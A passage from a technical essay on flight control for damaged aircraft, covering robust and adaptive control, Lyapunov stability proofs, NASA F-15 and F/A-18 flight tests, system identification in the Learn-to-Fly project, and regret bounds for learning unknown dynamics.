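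A drone with two rotors can directly control only two quantities. Sun and his colleagues chose height and the tilt error along one axis fixed to the spinning body. The drone can't directly control the error along the other axis, and whether that error dies away depends on the angle of the chosen axis. In simulation, they commanded the drone to move 3 metres sideways. It succeeded with the axis at 105 degrees, but crashed at 70 degrees because the rotors had too little effect on the chosen tilt, and at 140 degrees because the uncontrolled tilt grew.

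In the wind tunnel, the controller stabilised the drone in wind of more than 8 metres per second, over half the drone's normal top speed. Sun and colleagues report that the controller did better in strong wind than a linear-quadratic regulator, the type of optimal controller for which Doyle's predecessors had offered their guarantees.

This is strong evidence that INDI can cope with aerodynamic forces that nobody has modelled. It is much weaker evidence about unforeseen failures, since the control law contains a setting that specifies which pair of rotors is missing. The stability proof also covers only small departures from steady spinning, but a drone that loses rotors in flight may already be tumbling. *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* (2020) addresses this problem of recovering from a large initial disturbance.

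### Unforeseen causes and unforeseen effects

The claim that robust control handles the unanticipated is true of causes. A law that stays stable with half the normal aileron effect does so whether a missile, ice or a maintenance error removed the other half, and its designer need not have thought of any of them. Qantas flight 32 is a plausible example. Its autopilot kept flying with half the ailerons out of use, presumably because the remaining surfaces still rolled the aircraft in the right direction and strongly enough. (The flight-control computers had also switched to a reduced mode, so this was not purely the work of one fixed law.)

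The effects still have to fall inside the set that the designer foresaw. If damage reverses a control or adds too much delay, the guarantee no longer applies. Nobody can be sure in advance that an unforeseen event will leave the plant inside the set. The same limit applies to a controller trained on randomly varied simulations, because engineers choose how far the simulations vary.

Sometimes no control law can succeed because the control surfaces cannot move far enough. Nguyen simulated an airliner that had lost 28% of its left wing. Level flight took 27.3 of the available 35 degrees of aileron, which left less than 8 degrees in that direction for everything else. When the simulated pilot made gentle nose-up and nose-down movements, an ordinary fixed controller let the aircraft swing from almost 40 degrees of bank on one side to 20 on the other. A fixed law designed for this damage might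 have done better, but the aileron hit its limit under every controller Nguyen tried.

An aircraft that is stable at one speed may still be unable to slow down safely to land. The ailerons' effect is roughly proportional to the square of the airspeed. If the aircraft in the roll example slows to 70% of its present speed and the push from the lopsided wing stays the same, the aileron effect falls from 5 to about 2.5. Holding the wings level then takes about 23 degrees of aileron instead of 11. A robust controller could make this correction smoothly until the ailerons reached their stops, but it would not have calculated the speed at which they would.

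## Adaptive control: adjusting the controller in flight

With its original fixed gains, the damaged aircraft in the roll example rolls at 14 degrees a second when the pilot commands no roll. An adaptive controller uses that unwanted roll to change its own gains until the roll stops. In the most widely studied version, model reference adaptive control, the flight computer runs a reference model that calculates how the aircraft should respond. The controller compares the real response with the calculated one and adjusts its gains to reduce the difference.

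### Three gains and one error

The obvious reference model for the roll example is the healthy aircraft under its original law. If pₘ is the model's roll rate and *r* is the commanded one, then

dpₘ/dt = −6pₘ + 6r

The control law now has three adjustable gains:

u = a·p + b·r + c

The first multiplies the measured roll rate, the second multiplies the command, and the third is a constant aileron deflection that can balance a lopsided wing. Putting this law into the damaged aircraft's equation, dp/dt = −2p + 5u + 1, gives

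dp/dt = (−2 + 5a)p + 5b·r + (5c + 1)

This matches the reference model exactly if a = −0.8, b = 1.2 and c = −0.2. An engineer who knew the damage could set those values at once. The controller knows only the tracking error, e = p − pₘ, and changes each gain by an update law:

da/dt = −γ·e·p

db/dt = −γ·e·r

dc/dt = −γ·e

Here γ is the learning rate. Each line multiplies the error by the signal the gain acts on, so a gain changes fastest when its signal is large and the aircraft is responding badly.

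Suppose γ is 1, the gains start at their old values of −0.4, 0.6 and 0, and the wing breaks in level flight with no roll commanded. The aircraft starts to roll while the reference model stays level, so the error is positive and *c* falls, which moves the ailerons against the roll. The roll rate peaks at about 10 degrees per second after half a second and drops below 1 degree per second after two seconds. By the time *c* has settled at −0.2, the aircraft has banked by 11 degrees.

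### A stability proof that depends on a sign

Changing gains in flight could easily make the aircraft harder to control, so engineers want a proof that it won't. The usual method, which comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is to find a quantity that is zero only when everything is as it should be, and to prove that it can never grow.

Let ã, b̃ and c̃ be the amounts by which the three gains differ from their ideal values. Subtracting the reference model from the aircraft's equation gives

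de/dt = −6e + 5(ã·p + b̃·r + c̃)

Now define

V = e²/2 + (5/2γ)(ã² + b̃² + c̃²)

As the gains change, the rate of change of V is

dV/dt = −6e² + 5e(ã·p + b̃·r + c̃) − 5e(ã·p + b̃·r + c̃) = −6e²

The second term comes from the wrong gains and the third from the update law, whose form makes the two cancel. V therefore never rises, so neither the error nor the gains can grow without limit. V keeps falling while there is an error but can't fall below zero, so the error must shrink towards zero if the command stays within bounds.

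The controller never uses the number 5, so it works with ailerons of any strength, but it does require that number to be positive. If damage reversed the ailerons, the effect would be −5 and the two terms would add up instead of cancelling. In the level-flight case, *c* would still fall, but this would now speed up the roll. The mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed in 1983 that a controller can in principle determine the sign, but his method swings the gain back and forth ever more widely until it does, which would be unsafe in a damaged aircraft.

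The proof also assumes that ideal gains exist, that the sensors are exact, and that the ailerons respond instantly and never reach their stops.

### Good tracking with the wrong gains

When the aircraft in the example above stops rolling after a few seconds, only one gain is correct. The gain on the command, *b*, is still 0.6, because the update law multiplies by the command, which was zero. The gain *a* has moved from −0.4 to about −0.42, although its ideal value is −0.8.

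If the pilot then commanded 0.5 radians per second and the gains stayed the same, the aircraft would reach only 0.36. The error would return and adaptation would resume. A steady command would still not ensure that the gains reached their ideal values, because holding one roll rate puts only one condition on three gains, and many wrong combinations satisfy it. The gains are sure to approach their ideal values only if the signals keep varying enough to separate the effects of each gain, a requirement called persistent excitation. In this example, a gentle, steady rocking of the wings is enough.

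An adaptive controller can therefore keep an aircraft under control without identifying what has changed. This is valuable in the first seconds after damage, but it also means that the controller's gains are not a reliable description of the damaged aircraft.

### The cost of learning quickly

A higher learning rate reduces the initial roll. It also turns the adaptation into a much stronger feedback loop, which can bear less delay. For small motions of the damaged aircraft, starting from the old gains, the figures are:

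| Learning rate γ | Highest roll rate after damage | Bank before the roll stops | Extra delay before instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 degrees a second | 11 degrees | 0.65 seconds |
| 10 | 6 degrees a second | 1.1 degrees | 0.08 seconds |
| 100 | 2 degrees a second | 0.1 degrees | 0.008 seconds |

At the highest rate, the aircraft also shakes from side to side more than three times a second while it settles. In *Robust Optimal Adaptive Control Method with Large Adaptive Gain*, Nguyen describes a well-known conflict. Severe damage calls for fast adaptation, but fast adaptation produces rapid oscillations, which can excite vibrations and lags that the designer left out of the model.

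### The X-15 accident

The first famous failure of adaptive flight control involved a gain that stayed too high. On 15 November 1967 Michael Adams flew an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, to about 266,000 feet. Its adaptive system raised the feedback gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then held it near that point, rather than calculating it from an update law like the one above.

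The loss of control began mainly because the pilot misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. An electrical disturbance from an experiment had degraded the controls during the climb and added to his workload. Near the top of the climb, the aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams had set one instrument to show roll, but he apparently read it as showing sideslip, the angle between the nose and the direction of flight. His corrections turned the nose further off heading until the aircraft was flying sideways, and it entered a spin at around Mach 5. The investigators blamed distraction, the misread display and possibly vertigo.

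The adaptive system contributed later, after the aircraft came out of the spin at nearly 120,000 feet, upside down and diving, with some chance of recovery. As the aircraft fell into thicker air, its control surfaces became more powerful, so the system should have weakened the feedback by reducing the gain. But the aircraft had begun to pitch rapidly up and down, and this oscillation prevented the reduction. The pitching grew until the aircraft broke up at above 60,000 feet, killing Adams. His disorientation had led to the spin, but the adaptive system probably eliminated his last chance of recovery.

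In a historical slide published with *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues blame the crash for a decline in adaptive control research.

### The Rohrs counterexample

Lyapunov proofs later made adaptive control look much safer, until Charles Rohrs and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined what happens when the model omits something. In their example, published in the early 1980s, the designer believes that the plant obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u and wants it to behave like dy/dt = −3y + 3r. The ideal law is u = −y + 1.5r. In the real plant, the control signal first passes through a fast, well-damped lag:

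d²z/dt² + 30·dz/dt + 229z = 229u

dy/dt = −y + 2z

The lag has little effect under the ideal law, because the real plant would stay stable with feedback about 17 times as strong. But the update law can drive the gains past that limit.

This can happen if the command includes an oscillation at 16.1 radians per second (about two and a half cycles per second). At that frequency the plant lags by half a cycle, so it moves up when it should move down according to the model. This has the same effect on the update law as a control with the wrong sign, and the gains grow until the system becomes unstable.

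The system can also become unstable under a steady command if the measured output oscillates. In the roll example, suppose the aircraft is flying level and the sensor adds a rapid oscillation *n* to the roll rate. This oscillation enters both *e* and *p*, so the update law for *a* contains −γn², which is never positive. An oscillation of 1 degree a second either way would lower *a* by about 0.55 an hour at γ = 1, and a hundred times faster at γ = 100. The aircraft would fly well until the feedback became too strong for an unmodelled lag.

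Engineers can counter this drift by stopping adaptation when the error is small (a dead zone), limiting the gains, or adding a leak that draws the gains back towards their starting values. Each remedy also stops or weakens some adaptation that the aircraft may need.

### L1 adaptive control and its critics

In L1 adaptive control, which Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan developed in the 2000s, an estimator very quickly works out what correction the aircraft needs. A low-pass filter then passes the slow part of that correction to the control surfaces and blocks the rapid part. Nguyen notes that the aircraft then no longer follows the original reference model exactly.

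Critics have asked how much of the result is adaptive. A simple version of the roll example explains the objection. Keep the old feedback and write u = −0.4p + v, where *v* is the signal from the L1 system. Put everything unknown about the aircraft into a single term σ, measured as an equivalent aileron deflection:

dp/dt = −6p + 10(v + σ)

If the estimator is extremely fast, it effectively calculates σ = (dp/dt + 6p)/10 − v at every moment. The ideal signal would be 0.6r − σ, and a filter of bandwidth ω moves *v* towards it:

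dv/dt = ω(0.6r − σ − v) = ω[0.6(r − p) − 0.1·dp/dt]

Starting from rest, this gives

v = −0.1ω·p + 0.6ω∫(r − p)dt

The unknown term has vanished, leaving fixed gains on the roll rate and the accumulated error. This is an ordinary proportional-integral controller, which would bring the damaged aircraft to exactly the commanded roll rate with or without an estimator.

Petros Ioannou, Anuradha Annaswamy and colleagues argued in 2014 that adding the filter to an adaptive scheme can also reduce the scheme's stability margins. Supporters can reply that the design is meant to behave predictably, since a controller that closely resembles a fixed one is easier to analyse. I find the objection persuasive as a point about what to call the method, because the algebra leaves little adaptation in this simple case. It matters less to a pilot, who needs the aircraft to respond properly whatever its controller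 is called.

### NASA's F-15 with a jammed tail surface

NASA's tests on a modified F-15 fighter are among the best evidence on adaptive control because the same pilots flew the same failures with adaptation on and off. The aircraft's two stabilators, horizontal tail surfaces that move as a whole, provide most of its pitch and roll control. In 2006 the team commanded the left one to freeze. When a pilot then pulled the stick back, the aircraft pitched half as much as expected and also rolled strongly, which the pilot didn't want.

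The controller combined dynamic inversion, a reference model and ordinary error feedback with a neural network that learned in flight. The network was essentially a sum of signals, each multiplied by an adjustable weight, so the weights served the same purpose as *a*, *b* and *c*. Limits and dead zones guarded against excessive learning.

Two pilots flew in close formation and rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). A rating of 3 or better means that the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, give these ratings for holding a precise position:

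| Position of the jammed surface | Pilot A, adaptation off | Pilot A, adaptation on | Pilot B, adaptation off | Pilot B, adaptation on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position for level flight | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in both |

Both pilots had rated the healthy aircraft 2. Adaptation usually improved the pitch response, but in two cases it led pilot B into a pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses get out of step and keep each other going.

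The engineers traced this oscillation to one weight that fed roll measurements into pitch control. They calculated that a larger value of a second weight would have restored a normal roll response. The second weight had stayed almost constant because the roll errors, even during the oscillation, were inside its dead zone. The team had set the dead zones at 120% of the errors seen in simulated flights of a healthy aircraft, to prevent needless learning.

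The pilots adapted too. When pilot A first met the failure, he called the aircraft "real unpredictable in pitch" and rated it 5. On a later flight, without help from the network, he gave the same failure a better rating of 3. The pilots had begun to move the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll, apparently without realising it. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues write in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that this ability exceeded their expectations, and they suggest using guest pilots who have not practised on the milder failures. This is a rare direct observation of a person and a machine adapting to the same fault, and the person adapted at least as well as the machine.

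Burken and colleagues found that one of the network's inputs was closely related to the error it learned from, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction. Delays of 50 to 63 milliseconds between the network and the flight computer made this worse. (In the roll example, a delay that long would be tolerable at γ = 10 but not at γ = 100.) The team then redesigned the network by removing the input, simplifying the dead zones, slowing learning during violent manoeuvres and adding a leak.

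With the surface jammed in its normal position, the average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the first network and 3 with the redesigned one. In rolls from one bank angle to another, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 degrees a second to 7. Burken and colleagues say that a definitive rating would need more data. The designers had also already studied this failure in detail, so the improvement shows that they could repair their design but is weaker evidence of how the controller would handle an unfamiliar fault.

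### The F-15 with destabilised pitch

The same aircraft's computers kept it stable in pitch by moving its canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing. The team could make the aircraft less stable by changing or reversing that movement, without removing anything.

Adaptation was more successful here. Bomben and colleagues report that in the milder version of the failure, the rating for precise formation flying improved from 3 to 2 for one pilot and from 4 to 2 for the other. Pilot B still found that adaptation made sideways control slightly worse in a tracking task during a hard turn.

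Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports the safety margins measured for more severe versions. In the worst one flown both with and without adaptation, the aircraft would have lost stability if its pitch control had weakened by 18% without adaptation, or by 44% with it. Adaptation also raised the extra lag the aircraft could tolerate from 17 to 46 degrees of a cycle. These large gains come from measured responses rather than pilots' opinions.

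But the weights did not settle. A pilot moved the stick back and forth faster and faster to measure the margins, and this changed the weights considerably. When he repeated the test, they changed again. The aircraft then followed its reference model more closely, but its margin against fast oscillations had shrunk. The adaptive system did not measure its own stability margin, so it could keep improving its tracking while making the aircraft less safe, until an oscillation began.

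### Simpler laws on an F/A-18

NASA next tried adaptive laws with only one or two adjustable gains for pitch and for roll, partly because simpler software is easier to verify. *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, by Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, compares three of these laws with a fixed controller on a full-size F/A-18.

The simplest law in effect adjusted only the gain *a*. The second added damping to the learning and slowed it during large motions. The third also had a constant term like *c*. The engineers simulated an 80% loss of pitch damping and a roll failure so severe that the air amplified a roll instead of resisting it.

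All three laws helped with the initial manoeuvre into position, but helped less consistently with precise tracking. With the pitch failure and the fixed controller, one pilot had to work so hard that he lost too much airspeed to finish the task. He completed it with each adaptive law, although both pilots complained that all three made the aircraft unpredictable. The error figures did not always match the pilots' ratings. With the second law, one pilot tracked the reference model about as well as in the healthy aircraft, yet gave the damaged aircraft a worse rating, 5 compared with 2.

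The worst moment came with the second law and the roll failure, as one pilot flew in formation behind another aircraft. Swirling air from the leader's wingtip pushed steadily on one wing. The law had no constant term to balance that push, so the adaptation changed the gain on roll rate instead. That gain had already reached the right value to cancel the failure. It fell to zero, which brought the failure back, and then moved the same distance in the wrong direction, which doubled the failure. A severe roll oscillation followed.

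The third law could balance such a push, and it restored satisfactory ratings for precise formation flying with the roll failure. But on the healthy aircraft it interfered with the pilot's pitch commands, and its rating for moving onto a target was only 5. The simplest law helped least but had no significant side effects in flight. In earlier simulations it had become unstable when the fault didn't match its single gain or the pilot moved the controls quickly.

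### Flights with missing parts

The NASA aircraft were whole, with failures created in software. Small unmanned aircraft can lose real parts.

*Flight test results of adaptive controllers in presence of severe structural damage* (Chowdhary, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) describes flights of Georgia Tech's twin-engined Twinstar with 25% of its left wing missing. The researchers tested two adaptive laws, one of which used a neural network, and concluded that both could feasibly keep such an aircraft flying safely.

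In Athena's 2007 flights, the subscale F/A-18 shed its right aileron after climbing to altitude, according to slides by Rockwell Collins (2008). FlightGlobal reported that this first demonstration covered only lateral control and that the company wanted to try more severe damage. The aircraft lost nearly half of its right wing on one follow-up flight and almost 60% on the next, according to a company release carried by Airframer. DARPA said that the aircraft recovered within seconds and that the software then restored most of its original flying qualities in a few minutes.

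These losses were real and severe, and the aircraft landed autonomously. But a fixed robust law might also have survived the loss of an aileron, and only matched flights with adaptation switched off could show how much the adaptation contributed. Jourdan, an engineer at Athena, wrote that the 2007 flights replicated simulation results, so the team had already tested the damage in software.

The more recent *Experimental Flight Testing of a Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Autopilot for Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (Lee, Spencer and colleagues, 2022) tested an algorithm that adjusts the gains by calculating which ones would have done better on recent data. In simulation, it recovered normal path-following with one aileron stuck at an unknown angle. It could even learn usable gains when the researchers switched the original controller off completely. The researchers did not test the stuck aileron in flight.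 They instead deliberately weakened the gains of a healthy model aircraft to test whether the algorithm could repair bad tuning, which is an easier problem because the aircraft's controls all still work. They also used different learning settings for the simulations and the flights.

### What the test teams had chosen in advance

In all of these trials the engineers knew the failure beforehand, but the controller had no advance information about it. The F-15 team listed the jammed positions and canard settings to be tested, and excluded larger jams because switching back to the normal controller might have jolted the aircraft too violently. They flew the failures in order of increasing severity, after checking the loads each would put on the structure.

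These precautions are sensible with a pilot on board, and a controller that receives no information about a fault still has to respond to it without help. But designers also choose inputs, limits and learning rates by trying out failures. Bomben and colleagues admit that their system needed a lot of tuning, and that this "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure".

A better test would also keep the failure secret from the designers. A separate team would choose the failure after the designers had fixed every setting, then fly the aircraft with adaptation on and off. Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky made the on-off comparison in *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, flying a small remotely piloted airliner under a robust fixed controller with and without an adaptive addition. A robust fixed controller is a fairer baseline than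 a weak one.

### Certification

Regulators approve a conventional control law partly by checking its stability margins across the flight envelope. Nguyen wrote in 2009 that engineers had no standard tool for calculating such margins for a nonlinear adaptive controller, and called this a barrier to certification. To measure margins, Bosworth had to hold the controller's changing weights at an average value, which he describes as a somewhat arbitrary choice. The margins also depended on which manoeuvres the pilot had just flown, so two identical aircraft with the same damage could have different margins.

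Airliners still rely on fixed and scheduled control laws, and adaptive control has no settled route to approval as the main flight control of a passenger aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only systems that finish learning before approval, so it does not cover a network that keeps changing its weights in flight, as the F-15's did.

Adaptive control has advanced further in vehicles without passengers or where its role is small. Nguyen mentions many successful tests on guided bombs. *Full Scale Advanced Systems Testbed (FAST)* (Miller, 2014) lists a 2013 project that used NASA's F/A-18 to test adaptive control for launch vehicles. NASA included an adaptive control law in the autopilot of its Space Launch System rocket, which first flew in November 2022. The law can only raise or lower the strength of an already well-tested controller,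 within fixed limits.

Limits of this kind make approval easier because engineers can check the worst that the adaptation could do. The F-15 had a limiter that allowed large, slow corrections but switched the research system off if the network's commands moved too far too quickly, which sometimes happened during aggressive flying. After severe damage, the aircraft might need a large, rapid correction, which a limiter would have difficulty distinguishing from a software fault.

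## Learning a new model of a damaged aircraft

An adaptive controller can hold a damaged aircraft level without identifying what has changed. But it gives no warning that flying slower would be dangerous, which the crew of El Al flight 1862 needed to know.

The alternative is to estimate a mathematical model of how the aircraft now responds, using measured inputs and responses, and then calculate a new control law from that model. Engineers call the estimation step system identification. The crew of Qantas flight 32 did a rough version of system identification by hand when they tried the controls before each change of configuration.

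### Four measurements in the roll example

The damaged aircraft in the roll example obeys dp/dt = −2p + 5u + 1. Suppose the controller knows the damping, −2, but not the other two numbers. Let *b* be the ailerons' effect and *d* the push from the lopsided wing. Then

y = dp/dt + 2p = b·u + d

The controller can calculate *y* from its sensors and it knows *u*, so each measurement gives one equation in two unknowns.

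Recursive least squares solves such equations as the data arrive. The software keeps its current estimates of *b* and *d* and a record of how uncertain they are, so it has no need to store old measurements. It predicts each new *y*, compares the prediction with the measured value and divides the correction between the two estimates. An estimate takes a larger share if it is more uncertain or has more influence on that measurement. In matrix notation:

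K = Pφ / (φᵀPφ + R)

new θ = θ + K(y − φᵀθ)

new P = P − KφᵀP

Here θ holds the two estimates, φ holds *u* and 1, P holds the uncertainties, and R is the variance of the measurement noise.

The software starts with the healthy aircraft's values, b = 10 and d = 0, and treats them as uncertain by 10 and 1. The noise in *y* has a standard deviation of 0.1. Four invented measurements then give:

| Measurement | Aileron *u* | Measured *y* | Estimate of *b* | Estimate of *d* | Uncertainty of *b* |
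|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 (level flight) | −0.2 | 0.00 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 4.5 |
| 2 (level flight) | −0.2 | 0.00 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 4.5 |
| 3 (ailerons moved one way) | −0.1 | 0.45 | 4.4 | 0.87 | 1.2 |
| 4 (ailerons moved the other way) | −0.3 | −0.55 | 4.9 | 0.96 | 0.7 |
| True values | | | 5 | 1 | |

After the first measurement, the estimates, 2 and 0.4, fit the data perfectly, since 2 × (−0.2) + 0.4 = 0. But 5 and 1 also fit, and so do 10 and 2. The second measurement adds almost no information because it comes from the same steady flight. Like the adaptive controller's gains, the estimates approach their true values only when the signals vary.

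To make the damaged aircraft respond like the healthy one, the controller should apply u = (−4p + 6r − d)/b, using its estimates of b and d. With the wrong estimates, b = 2 and d = 0.4, the aircraft would fly level when the pilot commanded no roll, so the model would seem correct. But the aircraft would roll 25% too fast when the pilot commanded a roll, and the overly strong feedback would cut the delay margin from 0.60 seconds to about 0.18. With the final estimates in the table, the roll rate would be within 1% of the command, apart from a drift of about a quarter of a degree a second.

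Steady flight does reveal the ratio of *d* to *b*, which is the aileron deflection that keeps the wings level. If the ailerons can move 25 degrees and the push stays constant, the ratio alone implies that they can keep the wings level down to about 68% of the present speed. The ratio doesn't show how quickly the aircraft could still roll at that speed, which a crew would want to know before landing in a crosswind. The calculation also assumes that the air behaves the same way at low speed, but a damaged wing may stall early.

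### Disturbing the aircraft in order to learn

The aileron movements in the table are small, each about 6 degrees from the level-flight position. Holding one for a tenth of a second changes the roll rate by about 3 degrees a second, and the opposite movement then removes most of that roll. Even so, these movements disturb an aircraft that the controller also has to steady.

The controller still needs to make deliberate aileron movements in turbulence, even though turbulence already keeps the ailerons moving. Suppose the damping is also unknown and the controller is using the feedback u = −0.4p, so the ailerons always move in fixed proportion to the roll rate. If the aircraft has a damping of 2 and an aileron effect of 5, a roll dies out at a rate of 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 4. An aircraft with no damping and an aileron effect of 10 gives the same rate, so the controller cannot tell the two apart, however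 long it collects data.

*Online learning of data-driven controllers for unknown switched linear systems* (Rotulo, De Persis and Tesi, 2021) proves that a small extra signal can always prevent this loss of information. The paper's controller adds the signal only when recent data would otherwise be insufficient. It recalculates the control law at every step from a moving window of measurements, without first building a model. With four measured quantities and two controls, the window needs at least 14 samples.

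The method stabilises a plant that switches between several unknown linear behaviours, if the switches are far enough apart in time. Just after a switch, the window contains both old and new data, and the control law calculated from it may not stabilise the plant. Rotulo and colleagues prove only that the motion cannot grow faster than a certain rate during this period. They also assume noise-free measurements, which are not available on a real aircraft.

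### NASA's Learn-to-Fly

NASA's Learn-to-Fly project combined identification and control on a small unmanned aircraft. It aimed to shorten the development of new aircraft by replacing much of the wind-tunnel testing and later analysis with learning in flight. But an aircraft whose aerodynamic model is only a guess at takeoff is in much the same position as one whose model has just become wrong. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2021) describes the control system and its flight tests.

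The software adds small oscillations to the commands for the control surfaces. Each surface gets its own mixture of frequencies, so the software can separate the surfaces' effects even when they all move at once. For example, if one surface oscillates twice in two seconds and another three times, the part of the aircraft's response that repeats three times comes from the second surface. The oscillations average to zero, and the engineers timed their peaks to keep the total movement small, so the aircraft stays close to its intended path.

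A modelling program then looks for formulas that explain the forces and turning effects on the aircraft. It starts with a list of candidate terms built from quantities such as the angle of attack and the positions of the surfaces. It calculates how much each term explains that the others do not, keeps those that improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity, and estimates their coefficients by least squares. The program updates the model five times a second.

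The main controller applies dynamic inversion to the latest model and resets its gains to suit the newly estimated dynamics. An L1 adaptive layer corrects the remaining error, and this correction matters most while the model is still poor. These controllers run 50 times a second.

In simulation, the team ran into the conflict between learning and stability. When the controller suppressed disturbances too well, the modelling program had trouble learning how the aircraft behaved, so the engineers had to find a compromise.

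In the first two flights the aircraft was stable, and a remote pilot flew it while the software learned. The autopilot then took over smoothly and followed its route. Only one of the flights used the L1 layer. Both tracked commands well, with small steady errors, but Snyder and colleagues warn that the two controllers had different learned models, so the flights do not show which was better.

### Learning to fly an unstable aircraft

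The next flights more closely resembled an emergency. The team made the aircraft unstable with a hidden feedback loop that moved the left elevator, a surface on the tail that controls pitch, in response to the angle of attack. The learning software could neither command the left elevator nor measure its position, and it started with a model of a stable aircraft.

The static margin measures an aircraft's stability in pitch. It is the distance from the centre of gravity back to the point where changes in lift act, as a percentage of the wing's average front-to-back width. A negative margin means the aircraft is unstable. The team tried a margin of about −10% on one flight and −16.4% on the next.

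| Change | Remote pilot | Automatic system |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch, −10% margin | Kept control with large stick movements and moderate swings of the nose | Stabilised the aircraft and followed its route |
| Pitch, −16.4% margin | Barely kept control, even with the stick at or near its limits | Oscillated a couple of times, then followed its route |
| Roll, about neutral stability | Large oscillations on the first attempt, better control on the second | A few oscillations, then followed its route |

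For the first few seconds of the −16.4% flight, the controller used the wrong model and the nose swung widely, but the L1 layer kept the aircraft under control. The modelling program then found that the coefficient linking angle of attack to pitching had the sign of an unstable aircraft. The controller adjusted its gain accordingly, the flight became fairly smooth, and the L1 layer had less to correct.

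This is good evidence that a machine can identify a serious change in its aircraft within seconds and use what it has learned. The comparison with the pilot is weaker. He controlled the surfaces directly from the ground, without feeling the aircraft move, while the automatic system had measurements of the angle of attack and pitch rate and could act on them 50 times a second. An ordinary fixed controller designed for an unstable aircraft might also have beaten him, so the flights don't show how much of the machine's advantage came from learning. The team never flew the unstable aircraft without the L1 layer because they considered it too risky.

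The tests were also limited to three flights with a destabilised aircraft. The team switched the instability on several times and always restored normal handling before the safety pilot landed. They had chosen the change in advance, although they gave the software no information about it. The mathematical proof of stability did not cover these flights, because it required at least 2.15 seconds between model updates over the range of behaviours considered, and the software updated its model every 0.2 seconds.

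Structural damage would cause a further difficulty, because the modelling program calculates the forces on the aircraft from its known shape and mass, and losing part of a wing changes both. At the time of these flights, the program also could not separate the effects of thrust from those of the air. A crew flying on thrust alone, as on United 232, would have needed it to do so.

### Regret: the cost of not knowing the aircraft

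Flight tests cannot show how well the best possible learner would do. Charles Fefferman and Clarence Rowley, a mathematician and an engineer at Princeton University, have studied this question mathematically with their colleagues. *Controlling Unknown Linear Dynamics with Bounded Multiplicative Regret* (Carruth, Eggl and colleagues, 2021) takes its motivating example from pilots who learned to fly and land severely damaged aircraft. Most theory of learning controllers concerns performance over a long time, and such a pilot may not have long.

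Their plant has a single measured quantity, *q*, which the controller tries to keep near zero:

dq = (a·q + u)dt + dW

The control is *u*, and dW is random noise. The constant *a* is unknown. If it is positive, any deviation grows by itself, and it grows faster when *a* is larger. The goal is to minimize the integral of q² + u² over a fixed time T, which penalizes both deviations and large control movements.

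Regret compares the controller's expected cost with that of an imaginary opponent who knows *a* from the start and plays perfectly. If the controller's expected cost is 30 and the opponent's is 10, the additive regret is 20 and the multiplicative regret is 3.

Carruth and colleagues prove that there is a strategy whose expected cost is at most C times the opponent's for every possible value of *a*, where C depends only on T. This result is strong because *a* has no upper limit, so the plant can be arbitrarily unstable.

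The controller does nothing at first. If the deviation *q* reaches 1, the controller starts a clock and waits to see whether *q* reaches 2. If that takes 0.1 seconds, the growth rate *a* is probably about 6.9, because unchecked growth doubles the deviation in (ln 2)/*a* seconds. The controller then applies u = −8 × 6.9 × *q*, or about −55*q*, which shrinks the deviation seven times as fast as it had grown. If noise has spoiled the estimate and *q* still reaches 4, the controller times that doubling too and raises its feedback more than 4,000-fold.

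No aircraft could carry out that last step, because its control surfaces can move only so far. The theorem assumes that the controller measures *q* exactly, that the effect of its control is known precisely, and that the plant is linear with one fixed unknown. By comparison, the equations behind Learn-to-Fly's controller describe nine interacting quantities, and its modelling program has to find formulas for six forces and turning effects. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that C is small enough to be useful.

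Later work removes some of these restrictions. *A Bounded Regret Strategy for Linear Dynamics with Unknown Control* (Carruth, 2023) treats a plant whose control has an unknown strength and possibly the wrong sign, as with reversed ailerons. Here *a* is known. When the plant is very unstable, the controller applies extremely short test pushes, each about 2.7 times as strong as the one before, until the plant visibly moves. The movement shows roughly how strong the control is and in which direction it acts. The bound holds if the plant starts at least a distance of 1 from its target, but again the tests may require unlimited control.

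Carruth, Eggl and colleagues (2024), in *Almost Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics*, return to the plant with unknown *a* and describe strategies whose worst-case regret is as close as one likes to the smallest possible. They measure regret with a ratio that disregards very small costs. Their results depend on an unproved assumption about the solutions of an equation, though their numerical simulations support it. If *a* is known only to lie in some range, the best strategy is to act as if *a* could take only finitely many values, each with a particular probability.

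They also consider a plant whose control pushes either the right way or the wrong way, with equal odds. They conjecture that the ideal controller would sometimes push infinitely hard for an instant to find out immediately which way the control works. Even this simple problem is unsolved. The theory therefore supports the general idea of learning by testing, but it doesn't give an aircraft designer a control law or a usable estimate of how long learning must take.

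### Choosing tests that cannot do harm

A single bad test could destroy an aircraft, so good average performance is not enough. In *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023) require every test to be safe under every model that is still possible. The learner starts with a set of possible models and a region in which the system must stay. It chooses a starting point from which the system would stay in the region under every possible model, observes what happens and discards the models that do not match the observation. More starting points may then be safe under all the remaining models.

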